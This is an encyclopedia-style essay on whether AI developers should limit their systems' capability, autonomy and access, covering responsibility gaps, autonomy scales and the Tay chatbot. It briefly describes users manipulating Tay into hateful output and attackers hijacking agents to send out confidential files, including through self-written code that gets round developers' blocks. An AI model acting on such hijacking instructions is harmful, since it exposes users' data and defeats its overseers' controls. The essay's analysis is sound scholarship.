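# The responsibility of AI developers to limit the intelligence or autonomy of their systems

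## What it means to limit a system's intelligence or autonomy

Whether AI developers have a responsibility to limit the intelligence or autonomy of their systems is a question in the ethics of technology and, increasingly, in law. It arises because most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following written rules, so their developers cannot predict everything they will do. A developer can respond by training a system to do less, making it stop and consult a person more often, or keeping it away from accounts and equipment it could damage. Philosophers, engineers and legislators disagree about whether the uncertainty creates a duty to take such measures, and about how much usefulness a developer should give up for them.

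### Programmed systems and learning systems

A programmed system carries out instructions that a person wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the typical industrial robot still follows a complete script, with hardly any sensing and no learning, in surroundings that its owners control as tightly as they can. If the robot welds the wrong spot, an engineer can look for the mistake in the script.

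In a learning system, the programmer writes a procedure for changing behaviour, and what the system does then depends on the data or feedback it receives. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used machines that play checkers and chess to explain how learning systems differ from fixed ones. The simplest kind gives a fixed numerical weight to each of several factors, such as pieces won or lost and how freely the pieces can move. It plays the legal move with the highest weighted score, and a human opponent finds its play rigid. A learning machine stops from time to time to review its earlier games, works out which weights would have best matched the games that ended in a win, and resumes playing with those weights.

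The programmer of such a machine chose the factors and typed in the rules, but did not choose the final weights, and so did not choose the moves. Wiener reported that in checkers these machines could clearly beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He also knew that they were clumsy at finishing a game, because most of them kept to one strategy from the opening to the end. It is useful to know that a machine is strong in the middle of a game and clumsy at the end, but no one can predict its next move from that.

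Present-day language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then from feedback on their answers, take this much further. Training sets billions of weights, and here too no one picks the factors. Testers can measure how often a model succeeds. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, rates each model by the length of task (in the time a human expert needs) at which it is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks around that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, though neither the model nor the task had changed between attempts. So a tester can state a rate with some confidence and still not know how the next run will go. The rate also carries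 over imperfectly to other work. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work and that agents did worse on messier ones.

### From Wiener's warning to the agents of 2026

Wiener developed cybernetics, the science of feedback and control, out of wartime work on an antiaircraft gun, as Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, and began to lecture on its social consequences soon after the war. His 1960 article attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in. Wiener granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A machine that works faster than its owners can follow may finish the damage before they know that they should switch it off. For example, a bottle factory set to maximum output could bankrupt its owner with stock nobody will buy. Wiener wrote that people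 need to be certain beforehand that the goal they have given such a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, took the opposite view in the same journal four months later. He argued that a machine "is not a genie" and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from rules the programmer laid down, in a passage reprinted by Today in Science History. One can accept everything Wiener reported about checkers and still side with Samuel, because they disagreed mostly about whether the machine's play was its own doing or its programmer's, and people still disagree about this.

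An agent, in the current sense, is a system that plans and carries out several steps toward a goal, usually using real software and files. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the agents, set the priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. OpenAI acknowledged that some of that rise may come from researchers handing over different tasks. The rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.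 AI performs even worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Capability, autonomy and access

"Intelligence" in this debate usually means capability, or what a system can do when it tries. A company that trains a writing aid for schools to correct spelling but not to compose essays has limited the aid's capability. Autonomy is how far a developer has designed a system to act without a user's involvement. An email assistant that drafts replies but waits for someone to press "send" has little autonomy. Access covers the tools, passwords, networks and data that a system can reach. The same assistant may be able to read its owner's calendar but not get into their bank account.

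Capability, access and autonomy are different things, though they are easy to confuse because companies have most reason to give tools and independence to their most capable systems. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from "agency", which is roughly what this section calls access. An agent that can call only a calculator can do very little, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. Another agent may have a browser, a code editor and many other tools, but still ask its user for feedback before continuing. It has more access and less autonomy. METR similarly separates capability from autonomy, since its time horizon measures how hard a task a model can do, not how long the model can act alone.

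Limits on intelligence and autonomy overlap somewhat, because restricting a system's access also reduces what it can achieve. A model without a web connection, for example, cannot look up this year's statistics, however well its developer trained it.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that a developer can make after the model's capability and the tools are settled. They sort agents into five levels by the user's role, whereas a rival scale ranks agents by how much control the program's code gives the model. To show that their levels do not depend on capability, they imagine one agent and keep nearly everything about it fixed. The model can browse the web, run code, write documents and use windows and menus on an ordinary computer that it shares with the user. Each time, the user asks for help working out how generative AI has affected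 the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

1. The user is an operator. The user plans the research and does most of it, and the agent follows along. When the user opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries; when the user opens a code editor to chart some data, it suggests how to complete the code. It takes no action that the user has not called for or approved.
2. The user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. They split the work: the agent reads and summarises reports, while the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's part at any moment.
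3. The user is a consultant. Now the agent leads and asks for advice, for example on which literature to explore further. The user can no longer edit the plan by hand, but can ask for a new one (say, with no number-crunching until they have seen the research questions). They can also pause the agent and have it redo a step.
4. The user is an approver. The agent displays its plan for information only and picks its own datasets. It comes back when it is stuck or when an action needs a signature: a login screen, a missing key for an analysis tool, a final yes to a report format that it has already chosen.
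5. The user is an observer. The agent plans, searches, analyses and writes the full report, and works around whatever blocks it. The user can read the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

The same model suggests search queries at level 1 and produces the whole report at level 5. It could also plan the project at level 1, but the design doesn't use that ability. A developer can therefore lower autonomy without making the system less capable. The main drawback is that the user has to spend more time on the work. Conversely, a fairly weak agent can run unattended if its task is simple and well defined.

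Feng and colleagues offer this thought experiment as a description of possible designs. They did not build the five versions and compare how much harm each one did. The thought experiment shows that autonomy and capability can vary separately, but not that lower autonomy is safer. They also give a reason to doubt that moving from level 5 to level 4 reduces risk much. If an agent can earn money by itself at level 5, and needs only a quick click of approval to do the same at level 4, the two levels carry similar risks. Users who approve a long series of requests may also stop reading them.

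Two features of the scheme matter for any duty based on it. First, the "user" is whoever issues the request, which can be another AI agent, so a low level guarantees a person's involvement only where the user is a person. Second, the test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels partly measures capability. They would start an agent on a set of tasks with no help, add user involvement round by round until it passes, and assign the level from the help it needed. An agent that its developer designed to run entirely alone, but that is bad at its job, would therefore score as less autonomous than it is.

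Some evidence suggests that AI systems get less autonomy in practice than their capabilities would allow. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures for Claude Code, its coding agent. The median turn, or uninterrupted stretch of work, lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The Decoder reported that Anthropic thinks models could handle more autonomy than they get, and the company cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The size of the gap is hard to judge from these numbers, because METR measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually work several times faster. Part of the gap also comes from users' own choices. New users let Claude Code run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions,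 and experienced users allow it more freedom.

### Who counts as a developer

If users can turn off a system's approval requirements, the company that trained the model is not the only one setting limits. A developer here is anyone who shapes what a system can do, including the maker of the model, the builder of an application on top of it, and an individual programmer working for either. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the system to use and grants it access.

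Several parties can limit an agent that pays a small company's invoices. The model maker decides what the model learns and what it refuses to do, which mostly affects its capability. The application builder writes the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step, and so decides where the agent must stop for approval. The small company, as the deployer, connects the bank account and can set a ceiling on payments. A programmer who wrote the approval check, or whose manager asked for its removal, has far less power than the model maker or the application builder but had some direct influence over that limit. One organisation can fill several of these roles, as Anthropic does when it makes both the Claude models and Claude Code.

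No single party in this chain can set every limit. The model maker will probably never hear of the bank account, and the small company cannot retrain the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to road traffic, where the car maker is responsible for the technical safety of the car, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the authorities for the state of the roads. The comparison is fair but limited, because drivers and mechanics have had a century to learn their responsibilities, while the builders and deployers of agents are still arguing about theirs.

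### Responsibility for a harm, and the duty of care

If the agent pays a forged invoice, "Who is responsible?" can mean several things. Causal responsibility settles very little by itself, because it belongs to everyone whose actions contributed to the loss: the forger, the model maker, the application builder, the programmer, and the company that connected the account.

Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists knowledge of the relevant facts and enough control to have acted differently among the conditions for it. Both conditions are harder to meet with a learning system, since the programmer neither chose the weights that led to the payment nor watched it happen. Some philosophers conclude that in such cases there may be nobody to blame, and call this a responsibility gap. Legal responsibility is whatever a statute or a court attaches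 to the event, and it doesn't always match blame. The law sometimes makes a firm pay for a harm that it could not reasonably have prevented, and a lot of blameworthy conduct carries no legal liability.

All of these concern harm that has already happened, whereas a duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions to protect other people before anything goes wrong. A builder who ships the invoice agent with no approval step for large payments may breach that duty on the first day, even if no forged invoice ever arrives and the matter never reaches court. If a more careful builder includes an approval step and a clever forger gets past it, that builder has contributed to a loss but may not have breached the duty.

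The responsibility to limit a system is forward-looking, so developers have to act on it before the system runs, when nobody can list what it will do. If the system is an agent that can make payments, this unpredictability is, if anything, a reason to cap them, even though it would be a plausible excuse after a payment that nobody could have predicted. Wiener took this forward-looking view. He assumed that the machine would surprise its owners and asked what they should make sure of before they started it.

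## The view that designers answer for whatever their systems learn

Some people argue that designers must answer for whatever their systems do, including behaviour learned after release, and that nobody should build a system for which no one can answer. They were mostly replying to a philosophical argument that "nobody could have predicted it" is often a good excuse when a learning machine does harm.

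### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the challenge its best-known form. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had control over it, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines often lack this control, because they cannot predict what the machines will do.
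3. So for a growing class of harms, it would be unfair to blame anybody.

The conclusion also needs the premise that nobody can sensibly blame the machine. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, assumes this for present AI systems, as the law does.

Matthias based the first premise on how people already assign blame for ordinary devices. An operating manual describes what a device will do, so an owner who follows it takes over control and therefore responsibility. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault because candles are not supposed to explode. Sometimes no one is at fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody would blame the technician, and society absorbs the loss.

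To support the second premise, Matthias changed the example so that the rover learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, notes how hard each stretch was, and steers by these memories. If it now drives into a hole, the operator gave no bad command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars. In a more everyday example, an elevator system learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but could not have predicted this particular wait. Matthias thought such averages were no help, because even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, that doesn't guarantee that any particular elevator will avoid errors.

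In Matthias's account, designers lose control by degrees. An engineer can read and correct the rules of an old-fashioned expert system, but can only probe a neural network with tests. A system that keeps learning by trial and error while in use has to make some errors to improve, and its designer has to allow them. It is also harder to test because it keeps changing. Supervision doesn't always solve the problem either. Matthias described a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, which is meant for places without an experienced pathologist and would be unnecessary if one were available to check every result.

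Society could close the gap by giving up such machines, but Matthias thought this unrealistic, because simpler programs cannot explore planets, control traffic or diagnose disease. He treated blame and legal liability together, but his argument is more convincing about blame, because people can be legally liable for harm without being to blame for it.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if an autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer and pointless to blame the machine. Since a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

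### The user's view and the designer's view

In the same year as Matthias's article, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders suggested that a machine could be a moral agent. Popa (2021) explains in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that they used "levels of abstraction", where a level is a choice of which features of a thing to observe. At a sufficiently general level, a person and a program can both count as agents if they interact with their surroundings, can operate on their own, and learn from previous interactions. Floridi and Sanders kept moral agency separate from responsibility, but a designer could still exploit their idea by saying that a program that has rewritten itself is now its own agent.

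In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) argued that a designer remains responsible for an agent however autonomous it becomes by changing its own programming. They accepted the method of levels of abstraction (LoA) but compared two levels. The user (LoA1) sees what the agent does, while the designer (LoA2) also sees what controls it, which they pictured as a table.

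A table of this kind lists what the agent does for each situation and input. If a phone company's support bot has an unmodifiable table, it follows the same entries for as long as it runs. It may still appear to learn, because it can store a customer's name and use it the next day, but the entry for doing so was there from the start. With a modifiable table, the bot can change some entries, such as which remedy to suggest first for a billing complaint, based on customer ratings. With a fully modifiable table, it can change any entry, including the ones that determine how it makes changes.

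A customer chatting with the bot might not be able to tell whether its table can be modified, but the designer knows. Grodzinsky and colleagues thought that a bot with an unmodifiable table is clearly not a moral agent, because from the designer's view the fixed table distinguishes it from a human being. They held the designer fully responsible for its behaviour.

The fully modifiable table is the difficult case. Grodzinsky and colleagues supposed, for the sake of argument, that an agent with such a table is capable of "learning\*" and "intentionality\*" and meets every condition that Floridi and Sanders set for moral agency. The asterisks are best read as marking machine counterparts of the human abilities. On that reading, learning\* is a change in the table that results from the agent's interactions, and intentionality\* is behaviour that looks purposeful from outside, whether or not the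 machine intends anything. Grodzinsky and colleagues concluded that the designer retains "strong moral responsibility" even for this agent.

One reason to hold designers responsible is that their choices persist when the table changes. In the support bot example, someone wrote the first table, decided to leave it open, and supplied the initial procedure for changing it. As Popa summarises the reply, the designer's intentions still constrain the system even when they are invisible at the more general level. Grodzinsky and colleagues also denied that people can escape moral claims by not knowing what an agent will eventually do, and called that ignorance "itself an ethical lapse". They held that designers share the duty to avoid harm with buyers, the people who train neural networks, and anyone who deploys an agent.

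Popa strengthens the case by asking where a system's goals come from. Her example is an app that monitors users' mental health and, when the signs are ambiguous, overestimates the risk of self-harm. The app may have learned on its own which signs matter, but people chose to have it overestimate the risk so that users would seek help. If the app fails someone, Popa would look at that choice, and possibly also at the medical professionals who thought the app suitable for that patient.

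These arguments show that designers remain involved in what their systems do, but not that they control it. Matthias could accept them all. People gave the elevator its goal of shorter waits, and the executive still got stuck on the 34th floor. The move from "full" to "strong" responsibility also suggests that the designer's responsibility diminishes once the table can change, though it is hard to say by how much. Both sides agree that the designer gave up control over particular actions, but they disagree about whether giving it up excuses the designer or is itself what the designer must answer for.

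The timing of the learning also matters. If a developer freezes a language model's weights before release, the "table" changes greatly in the laboratory and then stays fixed, so the developer can test the version that customers will use. Matthias's elevator, by contrast, goes on changing after its maker has finished testing it. An agent that writes notes to itself and acts on them later is somewhere in between. Matthias's argument is therefore weaker for a frozen model than for a system that keeps learning after release, although no one can test a frozen model on every input.

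### Designing agents for which people can be responsible

Deborah Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, and Merel Noorman thought the debate about the responsibility gap was misdirected. Their *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2014) starts from the position that humans are and always should be responsible for what machines do. They developed the idea in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), published in Technology and Society. They argue that if a gap ever opens, it will be because people decided to release systems without knowing how they would behave, and to do without the social practices that make someone answerable, not because the systems are complex. In their view, developers should therefore design agents so that humans can be responsible for them.

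They address their recommendations to managers, investors, journalists and policymakers as well as engineers. They recommend thinking of an agent as a "sociotechnical system", made up of software and the people around it, because anyone who looks only at the software will overlook most of the people who could answer for it. For a robot that delivers remote medical care in a hospital, those people include the engineers who had to test it properly, the hospital staff who had to train its operators, and the buyers who had to check that it fitted the hospital's procedures.

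They also want developers to settle questions of responsibility early, because design decisions can rule out some answers. Debate about liability for self-driving cars took off only after Google had begun testing them on public streets. A team that thinks about accidents from the start can build in a recorder that shows what the car and the human each did.

Another recommendation is to specify what a system can do autonomously. People called a drone autonomous because it could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier, which requires far less autonomy than choosing targets. If the drone needs an operator in unusual conditions, the operator has to know what the drone is doing at all times, and calling it autonomous tends to obscure this.

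Johnson and Noorman recommend thinking in terms of "responsibility practices". These are the manuals, training, professional codes, reprimands and public inquiries through which a group establishes who must account for what. An engineer who takes a job accepts its duties, and colleagues object if the engineer neglects them. New technology unsettles such practices, as drones did in the armed forces, so people have to work out new ones deliberately.

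This is sensible advice, but it doesn't refute Matthias. Johnson and Noorman start from the principle that humans are responsible, and Matthias denies that holding them responsible is always fair. Assigning responsibility by design also carries a risk. A company could make a night-shift operator answerable for a trading agent that acts far too fast for anyone to follow. This would fill the responsibility gap only formally, by blaming someone who had no control. The assignment is fair only if the operator has enough information, time and authority to intervene. Sometimes the only way to provide these is to slow the agent down or narrow what it may do, so the duty to assign responsibility fairly becomes a duty to limit the agent.

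Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, propose sharing responsibility with machines. They treat responsibility as a social role meant to encourage good behaviour, so an AI system trained with ethical constraints could hold part of it. A trading system, for example, could maximise profit subject to rules about where the money comes from and where it goes. Yet they also say that ultimate responsibility stays with the humans who create, deploy and regulate the system, which leaves the designer's position much the same.

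### Is it fair to blame someone for what they could not control?

The obvious reply to Matthias is that the designer controlled the decision to build and release the system. We blame drunk drivers for crashes even though they had poor control of the car at the time, because they were in control when they chose to drink and then drive. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that an elevator maker might be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that no safe alternative may have existed. But it is the main point for a duty to limit systems, because such a duty governs the decision to sell.

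Köhler points out that people already use agents, such as working animals, that act partly on their own but cannot be responsible for themselves. When a dog on a hunt bites a walker, we ask whether the person using the dog is responsible. Köhler argues that supervised AI systems are no different in principle, so users can be responsible for them as they are for other instruments. The comparison is strongest where the user knows how the instrument tends to behave, and people have had thousands of years to learn this about dogs but much less time with any particular AI model.

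Blame can't always be traced back to an earlier choice. Drunk driving is reckless even when the driver gets home safely, but releasing a well-tested elevator is not reckless, even if an executive misses a meeting as a result. If two firms take the same reasonable precautions and only one is unlucky, it's hard to see why the unlucky firm deserves more blame. So the reply justifies blaming careless developers, but it leaves some harms for which nobody is to blame, as with the rover lost in the sandstorm. The designer may owe an explanation, a repair and perhaps compensation for anything the system learns, while deserving blame for only some of it.

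Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide Matthias's problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and "active responsibility". A duty to limit a system's intelligence or autonomy belongs to the last kind, which is forward-looking.

Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He sees holding people responsible as a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. It includes demanding reasons and expecting someone to put things right, as well as condemning people. If he is right, the gap appears only when we insist on one narrow kind of blame. This fits how people behave after accidents, when they usually want an explanation even if nobody was at fault. But being able to find somebody to hold responsible doesn't make it fair to do so. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading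 theories allow us to assign and the responsibility that strong intuitions demand. Tigard's flexible approach helps meet the demand for answers, but someone who wants a culprit will probably still feel the mismatch.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes worth leaving open. In his view, some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs someone. For example, a hospital with too few ventilators has to leave somebody without one. People who make such choices can suffer badly for them, and others may blame them for an outcome that no choice would have avoided. Handing the decision to a machine could spare them some of this. Danaher doesn't claim that every gap is welcome, and his argument doesn't excuse a firm whose product did avoidable harm. Even in the hospital, somebody has to decide to delegate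 and choose the machine's criteria, so people still make part of the tragic choice beforehand.

### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a useful test because it fits Matthias's description of a learning machine almost exactly. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on March 23, 2016 to study how software could learn human conversational skills. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, described it as an experiment in real-time machine learning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), Tay analysed the tweets people sent it and incorporated their language, and Microsoft's tagline was "the more you talk the smarter Tay gets". Tay was soon denying the Holocaust and calling for black people to be put in concentration camps, and Microsoft took it offline less than 24 hours after the launch.

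Peter Lee of Microsoft said that a group of users had coordinated an attack on a vulnerability in Tay. The company had filtered Tay's output, run studies with varied groups of users and tested the bot under a range of conditions. Microsoft said in the statement, reprinted by Mind Matters (2018), that it had prepared for many types of abuse. Tay also gave nasty replies to people who were not attacking it. When a user asked during an unremarkable conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review tweeted that he doubted Tay could summarise an encyclopedia entry, it replied with a remark about Taylor Swift and rape. These replies don't disprove Microsoft's account, since attackers may have taught Tay such things earlier, but they show that the harm reached people who had done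 little to provoke it.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, the three critics of Floridi and Sanders, returned to the subject with the Tay case in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017). They argue that software which learns from the public always has this kind of vulnerability. In their view, the developers may not have anticipated this particular risk, but they should have expected that Tay might behave in ways they hadn't foreseen.

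That principle alone is too general to guide a developer, who can't prepare for an unspecified "something". But Microsoft knew that strangers would try to abuse Tay, which is why it built filters, and that the bot would learn from them in public. Nobody could have predicted the sentence about Gervais, but a careful developer would have expected people to teach Tay offensive things. Lee in effect accepted this when he took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He was taking responsibility for Microsoft's own lack of foresight, which the company's inability to predict individual tweets did not excuse.

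Miller and colleagues also say that Microsoft staff could have monitored Tay closely enough to stop offensive tweets before the public saw them. The attackers would then have had no audience and no way of knowing whether they were succeeding. This would have made conversation slower and more expensive, but that seems reasonable for a first day online. They compare Tay with Candid, a social network whose software learned to score users' posts as positive or negative and withheld those beyond a cut-off. Candid's makers restricted the software's access to the public, since it published nothing of its own, but let it go on learning about conversation.

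One defence of Microsoft is that it shut Tay down quickly. Miller and colleagues answer that this was reactive, and that it is unclear whether the company was responding to the tweets or to the outcry about them. They go on to set out four requirements for developers whose software learns from the public:

- They should control the first environment in which the software learns, so that it reinforces good behaviour and isolates bad behaviour. People who take part should be volunteers.
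- There should be better law, and something like the review boards that approve university research on human subjects. They think such a board would probably have objected to Tay.
- Developers should be exceptionally open about what they do not know about the system.
- They should test more, filter more and wait longer before release than they would with software that does not learn.

Only the second depends on anyone besides the developer, and none of them requires predicting individual outputs. But Tay is an easy case for this view because nobody needed the bot, Microsoft could easily afford the precautions, and everyone could recognise the harm when they saw it.

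### Answering for a system, or not building it

The view can support a duty to be ready to answer for whatever the system does. A developer who accepts this duty has to prepare before release by keeping records that can explain a failure, monitoring how the system behaves, and giving somebody the authority to stop it and put things right. The duty does not itself restrict what the system may learn, but it can require limits on what the system does. If an agent that pays invoices makes thousands of payments before anyone can read the log, its developer will have to slow it down or cap the payments to meet the duty. The duty also does little good when nobody can repair the harm, as when someone dies.

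For such cases the view supports a stricter duty: developers should not build systems that no one can answer for. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf took a strong version of this position in a 2011 paper that they quote in their analysis of Tay. They wanted artificial agents to be "boringly predictable", and thought that developers' obligation to public safety should lead them to restrict self-modifying code and limit the use of neural networks. Almost every prominent AI system now uses neural networks, so a strict reading would rule out most of the field. Their 2017 recommendation is easier to follow. It says developers should limit a system's contact with the public until they have tested it thoroughly in a controlled environment.

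Matthias's objection to going without such machines still counts against the stricter duty. Refusing to build Tay would have done very little harm, but refusing to build the lung cancer program could leave patients in remote areas with no diagnosis at all. Its programmers deliberately made it prone to false alarms so that it would rarely miss a cancer. A clinic that knows this, tells its patients and arranges further tests after a positive result can answer for the decision to use the program, even though no one can explain its result for a particular slide. If neither the developer nor the clinic knew what kinds of mistakes the program made, nobody could answer even for that decision, and they should not use it until somebody has found out.

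## The view that fully autonomous agents should not be built

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf wanted developers to restrict programs that modify themselves. More recently, Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues (2025) argued for a similar limit on agents in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They accept that developers may build agents with some independence, but oppose full autonomy, which they define as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". All four work at Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for AI developers and publishes its own software for building agents.

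### Five steps from printing text to writing programs

Mitchell and colleagues define AI agents as software systems "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". A plan is context-specific if the system works it out for the situation at hand, and an environment is non-deterministic if the same action can have different results. An assistant that has to find a meeting time for five people, some of whom may not reply, makes this kind of plan, while a timer that turns on the heating at six every morning does not.

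They avoid saying that these systems have agency in the philosophical sense, because that usually involves acting for reasons that come from beliefs and desires, and nobody has shown that AI systems have them. They therefore see no value in machine agency itself that could offset the risks to people.

Their scale has five levels, adapted from the launch announcement of smolagents, Hugging Face's toolkit for building agents. It ranks a system by how much the model, rather than code the developers wrote in advance, determines what the program does. The last column below applies the scale to an imaginary assistant that handles a public library's email.

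| Level | What the model does | Who controls what | The library's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces text that has no effect on what the program does next | Humans control everything | Summarises an email for the librarian |
| Router | Picks which prewritten path the program follows | Humans decide how functions work; the system decides when they run | Sorts emails into renewals and complaints |
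| Tool call | Chooses a function and fills in its inputs | Humans decide what the functions do; the system decides how to carry them out | Searches the catalogue with terms it has picked |
| Multi-step agent | Decides what to do next and whether to continue | Humans decide which functions exist; the system decides which to use, when and how | Searches, checks the borrower's account, places a hold and stops |
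| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | The system | Writes and runs a program to compare the catalogue with another library's |

The order and number of a multi-step agent's steps can surprise its developers, but they wrote every function it uses. A fully autonomous agent can go beyond the functions that people wrote for it. Mitchell and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of agent less sharply in an earlier Hugging Face blog post, *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), where they wrote that the developer of a fully autonomous agent still defines its "high-level functions".

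The scale does not account for human supervision. A programmer may approve every command of an agent that writes its own code, while a multi-step agent may run overnight unsupervised. Feng and colleagues, who define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, would call the second agent more autonomous.

### Fourteen values

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements from research papers, product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles to find out what people hope for and fear from agents. They picked out the recurring benefits, settled on 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and reasoned about how increasing autonomy affects each one. They report that some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy, that other risks grow with autonomy, and that for some values more autonomy can increase both the benefits and the risks.

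Humanlikeness is an example of an inherent risk. Even a chatbot with no tools can talk like a person, and a user may come to depend on it or trust it too much. Humanlikeness also has uses, such as simulating how people would react in an experiment that might harm real subjects. However, Mitchell and colleagues do not classify any value as having only inherent risk. Their main text says the risk from humanlikeness also grows with autonomy, while their appendix lists humanlikeness among the values that autonomy could affect for better or worse.

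Security belongs to the second pattern. An attacker may hijack an agent by giving it instructions to send out confidential files. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with third parties. At the fifth level, the agent writes its own code and may open a channel the developers never thought to block. This is the most important step in the argument because it is a reason to treat the fifth level as different in kind from the fourth.

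Efficiency follows the third pattern. An accurate agent can finish more kinds of work as its autonomy increases, but an inaccurate one can make a chain of errors that takes longer to fix than the work would have taken.

Mitchell and colleagues worry most about safety, partly because actions that are harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful. Mitchell gave an example in the Institute for Security and Technology's podcast interview *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (2025). Some people let agents summarise their email, and others let agents post on social media for them. An agent that did both could publish what a friend had written in confidence, with invented details added. The example is persuasive, but such an agent needs only two ordinary tools that developers wrote for it. It is therefore a reason to be careful about what agents can access at the fourth level, but is weak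 evidence against letting them write code.

Mitchell and colleagues' analysis is conceptual. They did not measure harm, for example by running the same agent at five levels of autonomy and counting what went wrong. Their claim that risk rises with autonomy is a plausible judgment about how such systems work, but some of their entries go too far. For fully autonomous agents, they write in the appendix that there is "No way to verify or establish trustworthiness", but people can read and test the code an agent writes, at least when there isn't too much of it.

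Their historical example has a similar limitation. In 1980, they write, computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The incident is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show that the danger starts at the fifth level, because the computers had not written any code.

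### From rising risk to a prohibition

If risk rises with autonomy, developers have a reason to limit autonomy, but they still don't know where to stop. Justifying a prohibition at the fifth level also requires showing that something changes there and that people would lose little by doing without it. The security argument supports the first claim. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues say they find "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents. This is hard to reconcile with their appendix, which credits such agents with "Maximum possible automation" and possible breakthroughs on environmental problems. They may mean that agents under some human control could provide most of the same benefits, which would be easier to defend.

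Some researchers want full autonomy because they hope to learn about human intelligence by building complete agents. Others want artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of what people can do, and expect it to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anybody builds AGI, humans should keep some control over it.

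Philip Reiner, who interviewed Mitchell for the podcast, thought this close to a contradiction, since AGI is supposed to be able to run by itself. But nobody has to let a system run by itself just because it can, so the position is at least consistent. Mitchell named a more serious difficulty. People want AGI because it would find solutions that humans haven't thought of, but developers have to anticipate the solutions an agent might find in order to make it safe. This is one reason she prefers models built for particular tasks, which have learned less that they could misuse outside those tasks.

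### Coding agents and the meaning of "constraints"

By late 2026 many programmers use agents that write and run code all day. Taken literally, the scale classes all of these agents as fully autonomous, along with some of Hugging Face's own software. Hugging Face's *Agents*, a guide to smolagents, describes agents that write Python code whenever they use a tool. The developer can run this code in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, or directly on a local machine, an option Hugging Face describes as "potentially unsecure". Another page of the documentation, *What are agents?*, says that language models "should have agency".

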